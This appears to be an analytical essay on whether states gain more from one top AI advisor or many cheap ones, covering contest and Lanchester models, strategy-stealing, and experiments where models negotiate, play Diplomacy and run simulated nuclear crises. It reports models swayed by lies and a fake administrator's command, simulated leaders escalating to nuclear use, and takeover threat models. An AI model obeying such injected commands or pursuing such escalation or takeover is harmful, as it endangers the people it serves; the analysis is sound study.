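The value of additional copies determines which government has the advantage, and the decisiveness of the contest determines how much that advantage affects the outcome. If copies add up well, a highly decisive contest makes the side with the cheaper advisors more certain to win, so decisiveness alone is not a reason to buy the best advisor.

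When a is 0, only the best plan counts. If a cabinet has to accept or reject a ceasefire, 20 copies that all recommend the same answer are worth no more than one. Repeated attempts may be worth more if somebody can tell which answer is best. When a is 1, the work adds up, as it might if each copy prepares a negotiation with a different trading partner. Copies whose work overlaps, as Sharp and colleagues expect of very similar agents, fall in between. The exponent could be negative if officials waste time reconciling contradictory advice.

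The example of the two governments is more extreme, because the first government's advisor costs 4,000 times as much as each of its rival's advisors. If it were twice as good, it would have the advantage only if a were below about 0.08. It would have to be nearly seven times as good if a were 0.23, 63 times as good if a were 0.5, and 4,000 times as good if a were 1.

"Twice as good" has no agreed meaning for advice, and the threshold depends on which meaning is used. In the formula, it means that one copy doubles a government's strength. If it means instead that an advisor scores twice as high on some test, and doubling the score quadruples strength, the threshold rises from 0.23 to 0.46. So a test score alone can't show which government should win.

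A government can use different advisors for different jobs. If the expensive one can be hired by the day, the second government could hire it for one day a month, when the cabinet makes its most important decision, and spend the rest of its budget on about 3,870 cheap systems, only about 3% fewer than it could otherwise afford. The first government would then keep an advantage only in decisions that can't wait for that day, unless the second government wasn't allowed to hire the expensive advisor at all.

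### Lanchester's laws and cheap weapons

A value of 2 for a comes from the study of battles. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for the rate at which two armies destroy each other. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) sets out the version for direct fire, in which every unit can fire on the enemy and be fired on. Each army loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units times the effectiveness of each one. If an army's strength is defined as the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units, then the difference between the two armies' strengths stays constant throughout the battle. This result is called the "square law".

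A larger force has two advantages, because it delivers more fire and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 20 tanks fight 10 equally good ones to the end, the larger force has about 17 left. The 10 tanks would each have to be four times as effective to fight on equal terms.

According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the square law applies to direct fire, while ancient combat with hand weapons and modern indirect fire each follow a linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers. In a line of swordsmen, most of the larger army has to wait to fight. In the formula above, a is 1 for battles under a linear law, so 10 soldiers can match 20 by being twice as effective.

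Lanchester's equations also leave no room for luck. Hirshleifer notes that the side with the larger force, after adjusting for effectiveness, is certain to win, so the equations are the limit of the ratio form as decisiveness becomes infinite. The square in Lanchester's law describes how much numbers add to strength, not how reliably the stronger side wins.

The square law fits advisors poorly because they don't destroy each other. Twenty systems could send arguments to the same undecided legislator, but her attention would run out long before the twentieth. The law is a much better fit for the weapons that advisors help to direct, and some writers believe AI will matter most in those weapons.

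Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that strategic advantage increasingly goes to whoever can impose a bad exchange ratio on an opponent, making the opponent lose more than the attack costs, and that having the finest equipment matters less. In a hypothetical example, a drone costs $2,000 and one in ten destroys a $4 million tank. Each destroyed tank then costs the attacker $20,000, a ratio of 200 to 1 in the attacker's favour. If a small AI model doubled the share of drones that hit, the cost per tank would fall to $10,000.

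Such models need little compute. Gupta and Reddie report that the Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a high-end Nvidia H200. In their view, an adversary needs only enough capability to exploit weaknesses in American forces, which rely heavily on expensive equipment such as aircraft carriers, and doesn't have to match American spending on frontier models. They conclude that the United States shouldn't judge a model's danger by the compute used to train it.

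The argument for cheap systems is strongest for target recognition, drone coordination and similar tasks, where each hit adds to the total. It doesn't show that a cheap system would give equally good advice about whether to start the war, where to attack or when to stop. An army can need both thousands of cheap models in its drones and a very good plan for using them.

There is also evidence that how an army uses its forces can matter more than how many it has. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) describes the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel who studied 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more effectively. The political scientist Stephen Biddle went further, arguing that doctrine and tactics are a key factor in the outcome of modern wars and can make superior numbers almost irrelevant.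 An advisor could improve both doctrine and tactics. But the Germans lost the war, so fighting better wasn't enough against opponents with far greater resources.

Planning can also change how much each additional weapon is worth. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated drone swarms that fought each other, searched an area while losing drones, and chased scattering targets. They wanted to help designers make choices such as whether to spend a fixed budget on many slow, cheap drones or a few fast, expensive ones. The better choice can depend on the software that coordinates the drones. When drones in the search could share data with their neighbours, performance scaled differently with swarm size, and adding an optimal route planner could also improve the scaling in one of the scenarios. These results come from simulations,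 and Clark and colleagues leave tests on real drones for separate research.

Quality and numbers may therefore not be as separate as q and nᵃ suggest. If a superb planner raised a from 1 to 1.2, a force of 1,000 drones would become about four times as strong without adding a drone. A force of 10 would become less than 60% stronger. A state with many cheap weapons would then have more reason to buy the best advisor than a state with few.

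### Whether a rival can use the same strategy

A better plan gives one side an advantage only if the other side can't follow an equally good one. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption relies on this point. He imagines that AI systems with goals opposed to human ones control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. The assumption is that whatever strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of influence, and decide later what to do with it. If the assumption holds, people can expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

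The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both need resources first, so the utilitarian can fight, trade and build just as the AI does, and they differ only in what they make at the end.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Christiano has in mind an AI system on the human side that finds strategies by the same methods as its opponent, or by equally good ones, so nobody has to watch the opponent and copy its moves. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore also assumes that both sides have equally capable advisors.

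In *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, AI researcher Jessica Taylor studied games in which every player picks an action and the rules divide a fixed total among the players. The games are symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. She proved that a coalition of 99 out of 100 players can expect at least 99% of the total if it knows how the remaining player chooses.

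The coalition splits into 99 groups of one, and each group independently picks its action at random, with the same probabilities as the opponent. The 100 players are now interchangeable, so each can expect 1% of the total and the coalition can expect 99%. By the same argument, any coalition with at least half, two thirds, three quarters and so on of the players can expect at least that fraction of the total.

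Splitting up helps when decisiveness is low. Suppose the ratio form divides the total with r equal to 0.5, and we extend it to many players by dividing each player's term by the sum of all the terms. The 99 then get 99% of the total if they compete separately, but only 91% if they combine their strength. When r is 2, they do better by combining, which gets them 99.99%.

Under Taylor's guarantee, a coalition with 66% of the players can be sure of only half the total, and a commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition of almost two thirds can't get more. The coalition must also know its opponents' strategies, and Taylor accepts that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. The most serious problem she raises is that a good action in the real world depends on circumstances. A port city and a landlocked one can't carry out the same plan for controlling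 shipping. Each would need to copy the opponent's way of turning circumstances into a plan, and Taylor had no clear account of how to do that.

Unequal advisors break the symmetry at that point, because an advisor's job is to turn circumstances into a plan. Suppose all 100 players have the same resources, but one has an advisor that makes it twice as strong as the others. That player gets 2% of the total when r is 1, 24% when r is 5, and almost everything when r is 20. The others may see that it is winning and still be unable to copy it, just as a chess player can know that an opponent is better without being able to find the opponent's moves.

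The 99 can still win if they can combine. By the formula for copies, their joint strength is 99ᵃ, which exceeds 2 if a is above about 0.15. Christiano says that a large majority need not copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying that strategy out. To do so, the majority must notice the threat and act together in time.

Some objections apply even when both sides have equally good advisors. A victim cannot copy a surprise attack that has destroyed its ability to respond. People also need food, clean air and a habitable planet, so an AI system that needs none of these could make threats that people could not make in return. Or people might spend most of their resources on living well. If people held 99% of the resources but put only a tenth of their share into long-run influence, while the AI systems put in everything, the AI systems' share of influence would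 rise from 1% to about 9%. Christiano discusses many such failures and concludes that the assumption is close enough to true to be a sensible starting point, though not really true.

Carlsmith is more worried about values he calls "locust-like". A locust wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't do the same without destroying what they wanted. Bargaining would not help much, since the locust wants the waste itself. A commenter replied that defenders probably have the advantage in space, with a chance of perhaps 80%, in which case others could hold on to what they already had.

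Differences in values matter less between two ordinary governments, since both want territory, allies and money, and both have to feed their populations. Each could use most of the other's strategies if it could work them out in time. Between states of similar size, the gap between their advisors is therefore one of the few things that could keep their influence from matching their resources.

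## What happens when stronger and weaker models compete

How far influence can diverge from resources depends on how much a better advisor gains for its user. Researchers have begun to measure this by having AI models of different strength bargain, play games and fight simulated wars against each other. The return to capability is steep if a slightly better model does much better, which gives a government good reason to pay for the best, and shallow if a far better model does only slightly better. It is useful to compare this return with what the user could gain almost for free, for example by writing different instructions.

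### Opus against Haiku in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the only one of these experiments in which people traded their own belongings. In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. AI agents with instructions based on those interviews then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the people they represented.

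Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later met to hand over the goods.

To estimate what the better model was worth, Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The mean price was $20.05, so Opus was worth about 13% of the price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. As shares of the $12 median price, these gains were 22% and 20%. Some gaps were much wider, as when a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 and an Opus agent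 sold it to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

In the real market, the average person took part in 5.4 deals, so an advantage of about $2.50 a deal would come to roughly $14. Much of that advantage disappears when both sides upgrade. If the seller's upgrade adds $2.68 to the price and the buyer's takes off $2.45, the two together raise it by only 23 cents. Each side still has a reason to upgrade, since whoever doesn't will get worse prices.

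These results suggest that the return to using a stronger model is fairly small, because the two models were the best and the smallest that Anthropic had. Opus could still be a good buy, since better deal prices alone would cover its extra running cost if that cost is less than about $2.50 per deal.

The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, and with so few people a moderate preference for Opus would be hard to detect. If a government can't tell that its advisor is worse than its rival's, it has little reason to pay for a better one.

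Anthropic warns that the agents chose their own deals, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the better one is worth having.

### Who gets the larger share

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured how two agents divided the gains from a deal and also whether a different deal would have been better for both, which the price alone doesn't show. They ran 9,840 simulated negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and get nothing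 if they fail to agree.

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the companies' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the highest possible joint profit, mid-tier models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. But flagship models took longer, at 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for baseline models. Each agent's instructions stated how much value would be lost per round of delay. After Liang and Xu subtracted that loss, flagship and baseline models were almost level, at 65.3% and 65.4%. Liang and Xu treat this calculation as a stress test because the assumed losses were very high for exchanges that take seconds.

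The tiers differed most in how often they accepted contracts that lost money for one side. Baseline models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6%, and flagships never. Almost all of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason step by step before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that does reason this way, accepted them only 2.9% of the time. Weaker models could avoid these losses with a simple program that checks whether a contract makes a profit, but no such program exists for treaties.

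Liang and Xu then paired OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. They also paired the three companies' flagships with one another. Buyers generally did better than sellers, so the fairest way to compare models is by their average share across both roles.

| Model and opponent | Share of profit as seller | Share as buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 65% | 52% | 59% |
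| Gemini 3 Pro against the other two flagships | 48% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 against the other two flagships | 43% | 55% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max against the other two flagships | 27% | 60% | 44% |

GPT-5.2 got a clearly larger share than GPT-5-mini, partly because it held out longer as a seller. But Gemini 3 Pro gained almost as much against two other flagships. Liang and Xu conclude that the company behind a model predicts who gets the larger share more reliably than the model's tier does. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because "flagship" only means a company's best model, and the three flagships may not be equally capable. If they aren't, part of the difference between companies is a difference in capability.

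Results from Qwen3-Max are better evidence that models have habits separate from their general ability. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the profit. Both sides were equally capable, so the lopsided result must come from how the model behaves in each role. A government might be happy using it to buy oil but would not be happy using it to sell oil.

The instructions had the largest effect on how the profit was split. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67% of the profit when delay cost the buyer little and the seller a lot, and about 26% when this was reversed. This gap of about 40 percentage points is more than twice the effect of swapping which model was the seller. A government could tell its agent to act as if it were in no hurry, at no cost. However, both agents in the experiment knew and believed both sides' costs of delay.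 A real rival might doubt a claim of patience, or give its own agent the same instruction.

Simpler games have produced more one-sided results. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in three kinds of negotiation. In one, a multi-round version of the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a pot, and both players get nothing if they never agree. As the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 units, and it did noticeably better than other models in that role. In another game, two agents traded resources and tried to finish with as many as possible, and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did best among the models that moved first. When the agents bargained over the price of a single item, it was the only model that tended to beat its opponents as both buyer and seller.

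Ríos and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini get similar scores on general tests but performed very differently as negotiators. This result fits a steep return especially well, because a small gap in test scores went with a large gap in bargaining. It also makes test scores a poor guide to which advisor to buy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller in these experiments but clearly weak as a buyer, and an overall score would not have revealed that either.

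### Knowing what a rival wants

Even the strongest models in these games had weaknesses that a better negotiator could exploit. Ríos and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each play 100 games against a copy of itself. The final price closely followed the first offer, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match). The first offer was often a round number such as 50, whatever the item was worth to the seller. A rival who knew this could gain a lot by making an extreme first offer.

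Models can also understand the other side without benefiting from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller which terms mattered most to the buyer. A skilled seller would use this information to trade, for example by offering the warranty the buyer wanted in exchange for a higher price. The model often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in its written reasoning, but then conceded those terms without getting much in return.

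Cosentino and colleagues scored each side's result from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for an ideal deal. When only the seller had the extra information, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. Requiring both agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

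This experiment suggests a reason why the measured returns to capability might be low, although it didn't pit a strong model against a weak one. If an intelligence service learns exactly which concessions a rival government needs, an advisor that grants them for nothing in return wastes the discovery. Paying for a slightly better advisor of the same kind might therefore change little. If later models learn to use such knowledge, an advantage in capability could become much more valuable, most of all to states with good spies.

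Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) go further in *LLM Rationalis?* and claim that models don't negotiate better as they improve. They had four small OpenAI models each bargain over a house 100 times against copies of themselves. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more. People who did the same task typically settled on $230,000, but GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled on $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept.

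Shah and colleagues' evidence is too weak for that claim. If a model bargains badly as a seller against its own copy, the copy is bargaining well as a buyer. The price therefore shows whether the model does better as a buyer or a seller, but not whether it would beat a different model. All four models were also small. The tests of bargaining power are more useful. Six versions of the task varied how much time pressure each side faced and how good its alternatives were, and these changes had little effect on how the models bargained. As a buyer, GPT-4.1 nano typically paid the full $235,000 even when it had the stronger position.

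### Diplomacy and the value of instructions

Strategy usually involves more than two parties and more than one deal. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate, often in private, and then all reveal their moves at once, so a player can promise to support an ally and then attack that ally instead. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that lets ordinary language models play the game without special training.

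For the ranking, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average score of 41.2, and Google's Gemma 3 12B did worst, with 29.4. Larger models generally scored higher. The scores also correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

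Duffy and colleagues report that the gaps between models were smaller than on ordinary language benchmarks, and suggest that strategic reasoning may level off in fairly small models. The costs seem to support the case for cheap models. Testing o3 cost $250, nearly 17 times the $15 for Mistral-Small, but o3 scored only about a third higher (41.2 against 31.1).

The scoring makes the models look closer than they were, however. A player gets a point for each year it survives until 1925, a point for each supply centre it holds (the territories that support armies and fleets), and a bonus for winning early. Judging by the scores, years count from 1900, so a model gets 25 points just for surviving to the end. If both models survived every game, o3 earned 16.2 points beyond that and Mistral-Small earned 6.1, so by this measure o3 did more than two and a half times as well. The return looks fairly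 steep rather than shallow if survival doesn't count as an achievement, and for a large country it usually doesn't.

The ranking near the top is uncertain. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 38.1, and its margin of error overlaps with o3's. Negotiation may also have reduced o3's lead over Kimi K2. o3 led by 3.1 points when the researchers banned messages but by only 0.65 when they allowed them, and that smaller lead could easily have been chance. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take its allies' territory.

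The models often wasted turns by ordering their units to stay where they were. When Duffy and colleagues forcefully told Devstral-Small, a small model, to attack and explained how, it won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. So a cheap model may do badly partly because nobody has told it how to play. Good instructions can help stronger models too, but the smaller models improved the most, so instructions probably narrow the gap.

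This seems to contradict Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. The difference may be that Anthropic's employees mostly described a manner of bargaining, while Duffy and colleagues supplied a strategy that the model lacked. Liang and Xu also point to a competition of 182,812 negotiations between AI agents, where the strategies 286 people wrote into their agents' instructions were a central influence on the results.

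An agent can also win over other players in the game by methods that have little to do with good strategy. In a separate test, several models tried to improve Turkey's relations with powers that all considered it an enemy. Mistral-Small played those powers. Reasoned argument rarely worked, lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command worked 31% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini persuaded hardly anyone by other means but could still succeed with the fake command. A weak model that knows about an opponent's security flaw may therefore do better against that opponent than a strong model that doesn't.

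### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Most games ended in a knockout, and the rest went to whichever side had the better position at the end.

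Excluding games between copies of the same model, Claude won eight of its 12 games, GPT-5.2 six, and Gemini four. A fair coin lands heads at least eight times in 12 tosses about 19% of the time, so these totals are weak evidence about which model is best. They also don't follow the models' general ability in any obvious way, since GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship and newer than Claude Sonnet 4 but won fewer games.

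Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that had no deadline and lost all three that had one. Two evenly matched players would produce such a complete reversal only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the same model in all six games, so a difference in capability can't explain the reversal. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and acted accordingly, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. Under a deadline, it was far more willing to use nuclear weapons, which surprised opponents who still expected restraint.

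The models' forecasts also suggest that the difference was mainly one of style. Payne asked each model to predict its opponent's next action on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were only slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2's, off by an average of 85 points compared with 97, but Claude won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four. Even if adapting how forcefully to act is a strategic skill that a more capable model would have shown, Claude also lacked it, because it kept expecting restraint when a deadline was close.

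Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have affected the results. Chance also affected the results, because the software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. This happened at least once in 86% of the games.

A high win rate also doesn't make a model a good advisor. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Claude, which had the best record, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. Few governments would call that a victory, and an advisor that helped settle the crisis early might have served either side better.

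### How far this applies to states

The largest gaps all occurred when a weak model made a serious mistake, such as accepting a contract that loses money or giving up most of a pot. The gaps were usually smaller when both models were competent. This suggests that additional capability may help less once an advisor is good enough to avoid obvious errors. It could help more again for a model much better than any of these, but no experiment has included one.

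Officials would probably notice the worst mistakes. For example, a trade minister would reject a contract that lost money on every unit, even if an AI agent had already agreed to it. Smaller disadvantages are harder to spot, as the fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest. A government with a weaker advisor may therefore avoid disaster but still get slightly worse terms on average. Over hundreds of negotiations, that would reliably leave it worse off.

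The stakes in these experiments were tiny or imaginary, and there's little reason to expect the 12% saving in Project Deal to carry over to large purchases. On a $1 billion arms purchase, it would be worth about $120 million, enough to hire a million-dollar-a-day advisor for four months. But hardly anyone knows the right price for a broken bike, which gives a persuasive agent plenty of room to change it, while a defence ministry has cost estimates, competing bids and staff who have negotiated similar contracts. The ministry can also spend months on a deal, whereas Anthropic's agents had only short interviews to work from.

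The opponents were language models too, and some of the winners probably exploited weaknesses that people don't share. A foreign minister won't change sides because a message claims to contain an administrator's command. Beating GPT-4.1 mini doesn't show that a model can find the weaknesses people do have. The simulated leaders also had no cities to lose and no voters to answer to, which may be one reason they never backed down.

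The models tested are also out of date. Anthropic called Opus 4.5 its "then-frontier model" when it published its results in April 2026, and several other experiments used older models. Newer models could make the gaps smaller or larger. The two models that made most of the ruinous contracts lacked step-by-step reasoning, which many cheap models now have, so the weaker side may no longer make that mistake. But a leading model that learned to use what it knows about a rival could get much better terms than the models Cosentino and colleagues tested.

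None of these experiments gave the two sides equal budgets. In each negotiation or crisis, one copy of a model faced one copy of another, and the side with the cheaper model didn't spend the money it saved. Duffy and colleagues could have run more than 300 games with Mistral-Small for what their 20 games with o3 cost. They didn't test whether a team of cheap models could use that money to find better moves.

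## Whether better strategic thinking stops paying

A team of cheap models can use that money to find better moves only if better moves exist. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a genius has no advantage at it. Chess leaves far more room for better play, and computers have been better than the best human since 1997. In pinball, the ball's path soon becomes so unpredictable that no player, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead. The million-dollar advisor could be worth its price if strategy between governments is like chess, but if it is more like tic-tac-toe or pinball, a cheap advisor may already be about as good as any advisor can be.

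### The argument for a low ceiling

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (November 2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence gives little advantage in long-term strategy. They were disputing the idea that an AI system could take control of the world by out-planning everyone, so they compare AI with people, not expensive AI with cheap AI. But if extra intelligence adds little to long-term strategy, a government that already has a decent advisor would gain little from a better one.

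The argument starts with a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge counts as short-term because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Raising a country's output over a generation counts as long-term because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the country has tried it.

Barak and Edelman then argue that skill matters less as plans reach further ahead. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks for later dates until historical averages do just as well. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to each other in ways that are hard to predict.

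In pinball, even a large improvement in measurement extends prediction only slightly. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk. A player who measured the ball's position a thousand times more precisely could therefore predict only about four more bounces. If a trade war worked this way, even a vastly better advisor could predict its course only slightly further ahead.

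For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The table gives average scores for several occupations in standard deviations above the mean. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the mean, and about one in a thousand scores more than three.

| Occupation | Score above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
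|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |

Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They don't, and the large-company executives earn about three times as much as the doctors despite scoring lower.

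Long-term strategy may also be hard to teach to an AI system. A developer can train a system by letting it act and rewarding it when it succeeds. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, successes become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, for example, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts would succeed. A chess program can practice on millions of games, but nobody can rerun a decade of foreign policy to give a system more attempts.

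Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will help most with work that people can check fairly soon. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisors, and another run entirely by AI. The human executive can ask for a recommendation and the reason for it, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and then see whether the share grows. The second firm might adopt a strategy that nobody can explain briefly and that succeeds only if the firm sticks with it for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work well in an unpredictable world, or that company boards would trust them blindly. So they expect people with short-term AI tools to keep pace with an AI that makes its own long-term plans.

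### Replies to the argument

AI Impacts agrees with part of this, but the essay doesn't distinguish the skill needed to do as well as possible from the benefit of a little more skill, and AI Impacts does. The benefit can fall with distance while the skill needed stays high, because working out which rules of thumb to use in a chaotic situation is itself difficult. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a smaller gap between a brilliant strategist and a good one, but it doesn't show that the gap is close to zero.

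The Swedish data also have another explanation. Leaders need charisma, experience, contacts and luck as well as intelligence, and few people have all of these. Suppose success depends equally on 12 unrelated traits, including the one the army tested. People three standard deviations above average in overall suitability would score, on average, only about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on that test, which is close to the figure for the executives. In this hypothetical model, greater intelligence always helps, even though the most intelligent people rarely become leaders. Edelman conceded in discussion that the point about executives might be the essay's weakest. He added that even if smarter executives would do better, short-term AI tools might give ordinary executives the same benefit.

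Whether better strategic thinking keeps helping depends on whether a person can use everything the tools find. One commenter estimated that the head of Amazon could read about 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI in the same job could take in roughly 30 million times as much. The AI might notice that two divisions had complementary problems, which no summary would mention because each division's staff knew only about their own. A human executive could ask AI tools to look for such patterns and recommend what to do. But an executive who accepts nearly every recommendation is in effect leaving long-term strategy to a set of short-term tools.

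The two governments face the same problem. An advisor in the second government's trade ministry might never get the information that the one in the defence ministry has. A single system with access to both ministries' files could find a bargain involving tariffs and military bases. But the second government could connect its cheap systems to each other, so this is only partly an argument for the most capable model. The advantage also depends on how much information a system can handle and which files officials let it use.

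Other critics say that unpredictability limits people too. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the argument from unpredictability, if it worked, would seem to rule out human planning, yet people do plan successfully. Anyone who claims that a far more intelligent system would do no better would have to show that humanity has already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. That is hard to believe of politics, where even experts often disagree about why a past policy worked.

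A planner can also avoid the need to predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. For example, a government that can't tell which of its gas suppliers will fail can sign contracts with four of them. But this partly supports the case for cheap advisors, because many robust plans are simple, and any competent advisor would suggest more than one gas supplier.

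Some forms of control need constant attention instead of one brilliant plan. AI Impacts gives the example of the weather, which nobody can predict more than about ten days ahead but people can partly control by seeding clouds. To keep control, they would have to adjust the seeding every day as new uncertainty built up. A government managing a currency crisis this way needs advice every morning, so a low price per answer matters more than it would for a single decision, though quality also matters if each adjustment is difficult.

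### Forecasting and persuasion

Barak and Edelman wrote mostly about long-term strategy, where success is hard to measure. Forecasting and persuasion are easier to test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming a superior kind of mind. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already near the limit of what is possible at both tasks.

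Tests of these predictions can show whether AI beats people, whether a better AI beats a good one, and whether either advantage is large enough to change who wins a contest. A government choosing between two AI advisors needs to know the second and third, but comparing AI with people shows only the first.

Forecasting accuracy has a ceiling that is easy to calculate. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event really has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% will score 0.24 on average, and nobody can do better without new information. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% will score 0.25. The best possible forecaster is hardly ahead because most of the error comes from the unpredictability of the event. The gap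 is much larger when an event really has a 95% chance, because the best forecaster then scores about 0.05 on average, against 0.25 for someone who says 50%.

An AI system has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament that people also enter. This suggests that AI can compete with good human forecasters, but one win is weak evidence about the size of its advantage. In the example above, the forecaster who always says 50% would still beat the perfect one about 23% of the time over 50 independent questions, so a narrow win could be luck. Repeated wins over the same opponents would be much better evidence. A win over people also doesn't show how much a government would lose by using last year's model.

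The evidence that AI beats people is stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested AI against ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. Canvassers were a natural choice of difficult opponent because earlier field experiments had found that their extended conversations could produce lasting changes in political attitudes.

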